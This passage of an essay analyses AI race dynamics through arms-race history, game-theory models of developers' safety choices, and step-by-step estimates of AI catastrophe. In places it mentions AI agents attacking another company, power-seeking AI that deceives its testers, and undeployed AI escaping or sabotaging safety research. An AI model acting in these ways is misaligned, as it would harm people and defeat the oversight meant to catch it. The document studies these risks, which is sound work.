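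Still, even enemies have reasons to share safety information. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Americans were safer if the Soviets didn't lose control of their bombs. Similarly, each side in an AI race is safer if the other doesn't lose control of its AI.

Safety methods for AI often make it more useful too, as the training method behind ChatGPT did, whereas a lock on a Soviet bomb did not make the bomb more powerful. A company that discovers how to make AI follow complicated instructions reliably therefore has less reason to share its method, because competitors could use it to make their own AI more useful.

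Developers do publish some warnings. OpenAI and METR, an organization that evaluates AI, both published reports in August 2026 after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But an attack on another company is hard to hide. No one outside the company sees a failure in an internal test, and published incidents can't show how many such failures companies have kept to themselves.

Secrecy helps safety in one way, by protecting models from theft. What a model has learned is stored in numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means a company can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A thief could remove a model's safeguards, and the leader in the race may feel unable to slow down if a rival has stolen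 its model.

Theft may do some good by reducing the incentive to race, since it is harder for a country to dominate rivals that can copy its best models. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) present this as a dilemma for the United States. Racing gains the Americans little if China can steal the research and keep up, but if China can't steal it, China has more reason to stop the project by force. Real espionage might fall between these extremes, with Chinese spies stealing enough to keep their government hopeful of catching up but not enough for it to succeed.

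### Handing decisions to AI

People may also give up control voluntarily because their competitors have done so. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose competitors use AI to make faster and better decisions. The executive starts taking AI's advice too, and because the advice is good, the job eventually amounts to clicking "yes, go ahead." A military commander facing an enemy with AI could end up in the same position and would have less time to think.

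The worst case involves nuclear weapons. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. A machine built to respond within seconds might have acted on the warning. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and that such automation might appeal to a weaker country that was falling further behind.

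They also acknowledge that AI might make fewer mistakes than frightened, exhausted people in a crisis, and that several nations have given assurances about keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons. But an AI that usually has better judgment can still misread an unusual situation, and an enemy might find ways to manipulate it. Keeping a human in charge doesn't help much if that person always does what the AI recommends.

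This danger comes from competition in using AI, so it could arise even if nobody were racing to build superintelligence. Slowing the development of new models would give people more time to choose which decisions to keep for themselves, but businesses and armies would still compete by using existing models. An estimate of what racing adds to the risk should include only the risk from delegation that slower development would have prevented.

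### Sabotage and war

Katzke and Futerman argue that a country close to building superintelligence would frighten its rivals. If they believed that the new AI could destroy or disable their nuclear weapons, they might attack its data centers or chip factories before it was ready. A country could race without running a serious risk of war in only three situations:

1. Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do. But then they are not racing to build it, and there is no race to win.
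2. The country keeps its progress secret. This is unlikely, because a project that size would be visible in its use of energy, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers.
3. Its rivals think they have a good chance of winning. But then the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that governments would attack. Political leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over what looks like harmless research. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from superintelligence. A government might still attack if it wrongly believed its weapons were in danger. Rendall and colleagues think this would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving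 itself. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The threat of sabotage might prevent a race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each country expects its rivals to sabotage any project that aims at superintelligence, so none tries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain time for safety research, but they doubt it would last, because developers will need fewer giant data centers, which are easy targets, as algorithms improve. A country might also bomb a data center because it mistakenly believed that a forbidden project was inside.

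Sabotage could lower the risk of losing control of AI but raise the risk of war, so its effect on an estimate depends on which outcomes the estimate covers.

### Whether a lead buys safety

The main safety argument for racing is that a developer can slow down without being overtaken only if nobody is close behind. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner writes that the danger is greatest in a tight race, in which democracies and dictatorships rush recklessly through an intelligence explosion. If the United States were a year or two ahead, it could use part of that lead to work on alignment, which it could not do with a lead of only a month or two.

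A lead can give a country time for safety work, but racing to get one may shorten it. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China and plans to spend six of them on safety. If it sprints and provokes China into a crash program that cuts the lead to four months, it will have less time for safety than if it had not sprinted. Theft could also shorten the lead.

The leader must also be willing to spend the time. Aschenbrenner complains that no lab would make significant sacrifices, which is a problem for his own plan, though he wants companies and the government to become much more serious before the critical period. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current government would do so. They observe that the Trump administration has said it intends to dominate AI but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

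It is also unclear what the winner would do next. *Winning Arms Races*, on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, describes a scenario in which America has built AGI and China will have its own in a year. The Americans could try to cripple Chinese AI by hacking, ask the United Nations to approve air strikes, share the technology, or simply enjoy a year of rapid economic growth. Unless they have a plan to stop China or reach an agreement with it, the same race continues a year later, with more powerful AI on both sides.

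Some advocates of racing accept that any winner would still face existential risks. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, calls on the "Free World" to win the race to AGI and also to avert those risks.

### If a rival would win instead

A government might accept all these dangers and still race because it fears what a rival would do with superintelligence. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence instead. It regards Chinese military dominance as just as bad as loss of control, so it goes ahead because the risk is lower.

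This choice may make sense for the government and still be worse for humanity. Suppose China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control. If the United States holds back, the chance of losing control is 2 percent (0.2 × 0.1), and the chance of Chinese dominance is 18 percent. If the United States goes ahead, the chance of losing control rises to 10 percent.

Chinese dominance would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, though Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence might let authoritarians rule for billions of years. If x is the probability that it would be one, holding back is the riskier choice when

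0.02 + 0.18x > 0.10

which means that x must be above about 44 percent.

An American victory could also end in tyranny. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country, which would make a coup much easier. If an American success had a 5 percent chance of leading to permanent tyranny, the risk from going ahead would rise from 10 percent to 14.5 percent. Holding back would then be riskier only if x were above about 69 percent.

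The result depends even more on what China would do. In the version without American tyranny, if China is 90 percent likely to build superintelligence when the United States holds back, then holding back carries a 9 percent risk of losing control, whether or not Chinese dominance would be a catastrophe. Holding back becomes the riskier choice once x is above about 1 percent. If the Chinese project were more careless than the American one, the case for going ahead would be stronger still. People who agree about the dangers of AI can therefore disagree about racing because they make different guesses about China.

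### Whether a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman claim that the usual reason for racing is a reason not to race. Advocates say superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have a strong reason to attack before it is finished. Losing control of it would be disastrous, because it could defeat any army. It would also have to improve extremely fast to stay ahead of every competitor, which would leave very little time to learn how to control it. Both countries would therefore be better off if neither raced.

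The argument works only against people who expect a decisive advantage. Someone who expects smaller military benefits from AI has less reason to fear a war over it, but also less reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think even superintelligence might not be decisive if rivals' AI were only slightly weaker. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue from self-interest, which they think could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

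But two countries can both prefer restraint and still race because neither trusts the other. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify an agreement, because a project to build superintelligence would look very different from ordinary commercial AI. Rendall and colleagues expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. Inspectors would then have much more to watch, so an agreement that worked for ten years might not work for thirty.

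Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, partly because they don't see the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. The United States has allowed exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it saw itself in a race for survival. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American belief in such a race to ideas that spread among policymakers after the release of ChatGPT, including the idea that whoever reached AGI first would dominate the world permanently. The belief could still be true despite that origin, and a secret Chinese project would leave little public evidence.

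Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race whatever happens. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because each country's behavior affects the other's. China has less to fear and is less likely to race if the United States holds back, but Chinese leaders may conclude that they have to race if the United States does. The probability that China builds superintelligence, which mattered so much in the example above, therefore depends partly on what the United States does.

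## Modelling the race as a game

Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, such as those of the United States and China. A model specifies who the players are, what each can do, and how much each values every possible result. Theorists then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player would gain by changing only its own.

### The prisoner's dilemma and its critics

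Advocates of racing usually treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither acted selfishly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the advocates' view in a table of payoffs, shown here with the United States and China as the players. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| | China holds back | China races |
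|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3 each | US 0, China 4 |
| **US races** | US 4, China 0 | 2 each |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore races in both cases. So does China, and they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

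Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute two of these numbers. They cut the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race, because of the dangers of a race, and from 4 to 3 for a country that races alone, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But even with their numbers, racing is never the worse choice. If China holds back, the United States gets 3 whether or not it races, and if China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A government that was unsure whether China would race would therefore still race.

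Only larger changes to the payoffs would alter that. If racing alone were worth 2.9, perhaps because even a lone racer might lose control of its AI, each country would do best by copying the other. If the outcome when both race were worth less than 0, because extinction is worse than defeat, each country would do better to hold back even if the other raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that extinction may be much worse than defeat, but leave this out of their payoffs.

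A game in which each side does best by copying the other is a trust game. Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is one. Roussel and colleagues show how a single model can produce either kind of game, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. Two countries choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. There are four possible situations:

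- **Preemption:** Both race, because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. The prisoner's dilemma is one version of this, and it is most likely when the countries are nearly level.
- **Trust:** Both would like a mutual pause, but each would race if it expected the other to.
- **Subversion:** The leader pauses, and the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.
- **Safe harmony:** Catastrophe would be so costly that both pause.

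A pause is easier to sustain if winning brings less of an advantage, or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a moratorium now, but that it is growing as more people come to fear a loss of control. The outcome of their model depends on how bad leaders believe a catastrophe would be, so two governments could be in a prisoner's dilemma simply because neither takes the danger seriously.

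Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, also find that private and common interests conflict only under certain conditions. In their model, developers copy whichever behavior earns more. Suppose the prize is large and close, and careless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. If the chance that carelessness ends in a setback is above 78 percent, developers learn to be careful. If it is below 33 percent, the group earns the most by being careless. The interests conflict only between those figures, where the group would do better by being careful but its members drift toward carelessness. When the prize is far off and most of the money comes from steady progress, careful developers usually do better.

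These results are about average earnings, and in the main version only the careless developer loses from a setback. That a 33 percent chance of losing one's investment may be worth taking doesn't make the same chance of human extinction acceptable.

### How much safety a leader can afford

The models so far offer a choice between racing and not racing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose how careful to be. A journal published their model in 2016, and several later ones extend it. It has these parts:

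- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which lies somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success.

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first, where *c* is its capability and *s* its level of precaution. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so it considers a rival's success as good as its own if *e* is 0 and as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

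Suppose everyone's capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader chooses safety *s*. To win, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its two options are worth:

Undercut the leader: *s* − Δ

Accept defeat: (1 − *e*)*s*

Undercutting is better if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the runner-up, so it chooses

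*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*)

With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety just under 0.2. The runner-up would do so, because that gives it almost a 20 percent chance of success and defeat is worth nothing to it.

If *e* is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40 percent. The runner-up could still win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of just under 0.3. Accepting defeat gives it a 60 percent chance of a result worth 0.5, an expected payoff of 0.3, so it gains nothing by undercutting. If *e* is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

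Sharing the winnings has the same effect as reducing enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the game a promise by every team to give away part of any enormous profits. If teams with an enmity of 1 promise half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own profits, they behave as if their enmity were 0.5, and the risk in the example falls from 70 to 40 percent. If they instead regard a donation to those causes as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, the risk falls only to 52 percent.

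A bigger lead always makes the leader safer in this model, but not in every model. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when a country that is behind will use a technology before learning how to make it safe. In their model, a larger gap reduces the risk if the countries are only mildly hostile, but increases it if they are bitter enemies.

### Averaging over possible races

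Nobody knows in advance how big the lead will be. Armstrong and colleagues therefore draw each team's capability at random, with every value from 0 to *μ* equally likely, and average the risk over all possible races.

The calculation is easy when *e* and *μ* are both 1, because the leader's safety then equals its lead over the second-best team. With *n* teams, that lead averages 1/(*n* + 1). With two teams the average lead is 1/3, so the risk of disaster is 67 percent. With five teams it is 1/6, and the risk is 83 percent.

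A higher *μ* means that ability matters more and skipping precautions matters less. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, a leader can be more than 1 ahead, which makes it completely safe even when *e* is 1. This happens in 56 percent of races between two teams and 24 percent of races between five. When *μ* is at least as large as *e*, the average risk is

1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*μ* − *e*)^(*n*+1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*)

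For *e* = 1 and *μ* = 4, the risk with two teams is 1 − 4/3 + 27/48, or 23 percent. With five teams it is 1 − 4/6 + 729/6144, or 45 percent. Going from two teams to five roughly doubles the risk when capabilities range from 0 to 4, and multiplies it by 1.25 when they range from 0 to 1.

### When information is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. The last case may seem odd, but they think AI research was close to it, because people knew what resources they had without knowing how hard AI would be to build. Their formulas give these risks when *e* is 1:

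| Range of capability | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0 to 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0 to 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

In this table, giving teams more information never lowers the risk of catastrophe and often raises it. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, which is unlikely when capabilities vary widely. When all teams' capabilities are public, the winner cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than every team being weak.

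The paper's abstract gives a general rule that more knowledge means more danger, but the results include an exception. When enmity is low and capability doesn't matter much, public information can be safer than private information. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 1, the risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both. If neither team knows either capability, the risk is zero.

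Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can also lower it. When each team knows only its own capability, with *e* at 0.5 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. A larger field is more likely to include a strong team that can win without taking chances.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, using a number called decisiveness to measure how reliably the better performance wins. A country whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's has a 57 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 95 percent chance when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more. When information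 is public, countries that learn they are far apart compete less, but countries that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, so openness is usually safer than secrecy in this model. The atomic bomb shows how ignorance can drive a race. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail.

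### Rivals who can watch and respond

Armstrong's teams choose their safety once and can't change it. Real developers can speed up or slow down when they see what a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh build this into *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The other parts of the model are:

- The capability frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead.
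- The safety threshold is the most advanced AI that safety work can handle. It rises at a steady speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
- *λ* is the hazard rate. It is zero while the frontier is at or below the threshold and positive when the frontier is above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.
- *α* is the rate at which a firm's profits grow as its own capability rises, and *β* is the rate at which they shrink as its rival's rises. *α* is larger than *β*, so both firms profit when they advance together.
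- *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profits. It must be greater than *α* − *β*, or endless growth would be worth an infinite amount.

Suppose both firms start at the threshold. If they pace, they advance together at speed *g*, their profits grow at the rate *g*(*α* − *β*), and they never face risk. If they race, their profits grow at the faster rate *α* − *β*, but they pull ahead of the threshold and face the hazard.

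In the simplest case, the hazard is the same however far the frontier is above the threshold. It then reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. For each dollar a year of initial profit, the two paths are worth:

Racing: 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

Pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

The firms' payoff from joint racing is at least as high as from pacing when *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the growth they would give up by pacing.

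For example, suppose *g* is 0.5 and *α* − *β* is 0.10, so that profits grow by 10 percent a year in a race and 5 percent with pacing. The firms would then tolerate a hazard of up to 5 percent a year. At 5 percent a year, the chance of disaster over ten years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent. The firms accept this much risk because they would lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about what everyone else would lose.

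There is also a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*. Imagine a firm that is slightly ahead, at the safety threshold, and knows its rival will always race. By slowing to speed *g*, the leader avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, but gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of its own profit growth. Above this cutoff the safe period is worth the sacrifice, so endless racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. If *α* is 0.15 and *β* is 0.05, the result is:

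| Hazard above the threshold | What firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| 5% to 7.5% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 7.5% a year | Pacing only |

Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If *g* were 0.9, firms would start to prefer pacing at a hazard of just 1 percent a year.

In the middle range the firms need to trust each other. Both would rather pace, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce an earlier model, in which a firm facing high risk wants to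 stop if and only if its rival stops. If Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said, their companies are in a trust game.

Even a high hazard doesn't guarantee pacing if AI is already far ahead of safety work. A pause then means years without growth while the existing AI remains dangerous. With a discount rate of 12 percent and the other numbers as before, two level firms facing a hazard of 6 percent a year would pause only if safety work could catch up within about 15 months. At a hazard of 10 percent, they would pause for at most a little over four years. If catching up would take longer, they race despite the known danger. An agreement to pace is therefore much easier to reach before the gap opens.

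### Hidden progress

Companies often have stronger AI internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh study this by assuming that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until it deploys its new model. A firm that secretly races during this time gains a lead before its rival can respond and keeps it afterward.

If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, firms won't pace, however open they are. If it is above the higher cutoff, they can keep pacing however long the delay. Between the two, they can keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. With the same numbers as before, they could tolerate a delay of nearly seven years at a hazard of 6 percent a year, but only about seven months at 5.1 percent, which is barely above the lower cutoff. Amodei's proposal to have outside evaluators work inside the companies would help by revealing progress sooner.

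In this version of the model, hidden AI poses no risk until a firm deploys it. That is a serious omission if undeployed AI could escape or sabotage safety research, and this danger would make openness even more valuable.

This seems to contradict Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous, but Armstrong's teams can use what they learn about a rival only to decide how much safety to cut. They can't promise to slow down if the rival does, or threaten to speed up if it cheats. When firms can respond to each other, seeing what a rival is doing makes such promises believable.

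Openness has a drawback in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart. If a firm can quickly detect that its rival has stopped, it can wait for that proof before stopping itself. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make both firms wait for each other, so neither stops early. Once detection is fast enough, stopping early works again. If trust is very low, because each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, both race until disaster.

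### The suicide region

Tan (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In this model, the prospect of a catastrophe that would hit everyone does nothing to deter a race, however severe the catastrophe would be.

Two countries are able to deploy AGI. *V* is its value to the country that deploys first, and *π* is the probability that it is safe. *D* is what a catastrophe would cost each country, and *I* is what the winner pays to build and deploy the AI. If the loser gets nothing, a country's two options are worth:

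Deploy first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Wait while the rival deploys: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when the country compares them. The country deploys if *πV* is greater than *I*, whatever the size of *D*.

Suppose *π* is 0.8, *V* is $4 trillion, *D* is $20 trillion and *I* is $1 trillion. Deploying first brings an expected loss of $1.8 trillion (3.2 − 4 − 1), while waiting for the rival to deploy brings an expected loss of $4 trillion. Each country therefore rushes to deploy, although both would lose nothing if neither did. Tan calls the range of *V* in which this happens the "suicide region." In this example, it runs from $1.25 trillion to $6.25 trillion. If *D* rises to $100 trillion, the top of the region rises to $26.25 trillion and the bottom doesn't move, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

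*D* cancels out because Tan assumes that waiting doesn't change the risk. If one country holds back, the other deploys an equally dangerous system at the same moment. Elsewhere in the model, AI becomes safer the longer researchers work on it. But Tan compares leading and following at a single deployment date, so a country that waits gains no extra safety. Tan justifies this by arguing that the race is already under way and each country should expect the other to keep accelerating.

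To relax this assumption, let *q* be the probability that the rival deploys if you wait, and suppose you lose nothing if it doesn't. Waiting then costs *q*(1 − *π*)*D*. In the example with a $20 trillion catastrophe, you should deploy only if *q* is above 45 percent. For a $100 trillion catastrophe, the threshold rises to 89 percent. The size of the catastrophe now deters you, because the worse it is, the surer you must be that your rival will deploy.

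This is also why Fudenberg and Koh find that a high shared risk can restrain firms. In their model, a firm at the frontier creates some of the danger and can reduce it by slowing down. Its rival would also lose everything in a disaster, so the rival has its own reason to slow down when the leader does. Tan is right about a country that can't influence its rival, but Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better if each side can see what the other is doing in time to respond.

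Tan also considers a country that believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. In this case the cost of a catastrophe, *D*, doesn't cancel out, and a larger *D* gives the country more reason to race. If it thinks its AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, a $20 trillion catastrophe adds $2 trillion to the value of going first. The people most worried about catastrophe could therefore be the keenest to race. Both countries may believe their own AI is safer, though at least one must be wrong.

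Sharing the prize helps in Tan's model, as it does in the model by Bova and colleagues. If the loser received half the value of a safe AGI, neither country would gain anything by going first.

### Why the percentages are not forecasts

Armstrong's 67 percent depends on how the model measures safety. In the model, a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and complete safety slows a team by as much as the difference in speed between the best possible team and the worst. If that difference is four times the slowdown, the risk drops to 23 percent. Nobody has measured the difference for real AI companies, or their enmity on a scale from 0 to 1.

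The 39 percent in the example based on Fudenberg and Koh is instead the largest risk the imagined firms would accept over ten years, which could be far more than the risk they face. It depends heavily on how profitable racing is. If profits grew by 50 percent a year in a race instead of 10 percent, the same firms would accept a hazard of 25 percent a year, which amounts to a 92 percent risk over ten years.

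Roussel and colleagues use a 15 percent risk of racing as an input, based on surveys of AI researchers. Averaging that figure with the survey results would count the same opinions twice.

The direction of an effect is more reliable than its size, especially when different models agree on it. Armstrong, Bova, Roussel and Tan all find that developers are more careful when losing the race is less bad for them. Their agreement is weaker evidence because Bova and colleagues use Armstrong's model and Roussel and colleagues borrow from it. The models disagree about the effect of information, so a forecaster should not raise or lower an estimate just because companies have become more open. The estimate should depend on whether companies can use what they learn to hold each other to an agreement.

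Thresholds also show what a person would have to believe to hold a particular view of the race. Someone who thinks a shared danger can't slow the race should be confident that rivals will go ahead whatever happens. Someone who expects companies to pace themselves without government help should think that the companies see the danger as large compared with the profits from racing, that they can detect cheating quickly, and that AI isn't already too far ahead of safety work. These beliefs can help to estimate how careful developers will be, but the probability of catastrophe also depends on how dangerous carelessness is, which is an input to all of these models.

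## Breaking the catastrophe into steps and multiplying

One way to estimate how dangerous a careless race would be is decomposition. It means splitting a catastrophe into steps, giving each step a conditional probability, and multiplying. For three steps, A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Engineers multiply probabilities in the same way to work out how often several safeguards will fail together. Nobody disputes the formula, which is a theorem of probability, but people disagree about which steps to list and how well anyone can judge the probabilities of the later ones.

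### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI permanently takes power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Such a system could fall well short of superintelligence.

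| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
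| 5. The problem grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent. He gives step 3 a probability below half because developers can limit what a system is able to do, and because tests should expose many faults unless the AI deceives its testers. At step 4, he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings. At step 5, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of humans losing power.

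In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to above 10 percent, without publishing new figures for the steps. Small changes would have been enough, since raising the first five steps to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent gives 10.4 percent. When he tried low and high values for all the steps, the total ran from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He prefers rough numbers to phrases like "significant risk" because they make it easier to find out where people disagree, though some critics would take this variation as a reason to give no number.

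### Where a race changes the product

Competition affects at least three of Carlsmith's steps. At step 3, it makes people more willing to deploy a system they know may be misaligned. At step 4, he expects the less responsible developers to go first and put pressure on the others to follow. At step 5, a careful developer that tries to contain the damage is at a disadvantage if its safer AI costs more or does less. He adds that competition doesn't always cause a race to the bottom on safety. Drug companies also compete to be first, but they have avoided one, possibly because of regulation and legal liability.

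His 65 percent for step 4 already allows for some chance of a race. Suppose a race is two-thirds likely, and that step 4 has a probability of 80 percent with a race and 35 percent without one, which averages 65 percent. The totals are then:

With a race: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 6.3 percent

Without a race: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 2.8 percent

A race more than doubles the risk in this example. But if it changed only the probability of step 4, the total could not exceed 7.9 percent, which is the result when step 4 is certain.

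The 6.3 percent estimate still includes futures in which nobody can build the AI by 2070. If we assume that developers are able and eager to build it, steps 1 and 2 become 100 percent, and Carlsmith's other four figures multiply to 9.9 percent. If a race also raised steps 3, 4 and 5 to 50, 80 and 50 percent, the result would be 19 percent. These three moderate increases nearly double the estimate, so it depends heavily on how many steps someone thinks a race affects.

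### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin at the other end and list four ways in which humanity might survive:

- **Technical plateau:** Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
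- **Oversight:** Some AI has destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first did, and so on. Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary people:

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
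|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The believer in alignment, for instance, gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent.

In this method, a race mainly lowers the chance of a ban, since no single competitor can stop the others. If a race cut the moderate optimist's estimate of that chance from 50 to 20 percent, the risk of destruction would rise from 6.25 to 10 percent. Once someone builds extremely powerful AI, both plateaus have already failed and only alignment and oversight can prevent destruction. The risk is then 25 percent for the moderate optimist, 30 percent for the believer in alignment and 72 percent for the believer in a ban.

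Cappelen and colleagues argue that every survival story faces serious challenges, and that the risk is therefore at least about 5 percent. They think a lower figure requires high confidence in particular stories, but giving each of the four a 53 percent chance already puts the risk below 5 percent. In a published reply, Rory Svarc asks whether the challenges make high confidence in each story unreasonable. This is a good test, because one reliable story is enough for a low estimate. Someone who is 96 percent sure of alignment will put the risk below 5 percent, however unlikely the other three seem.

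### Why the totals differ

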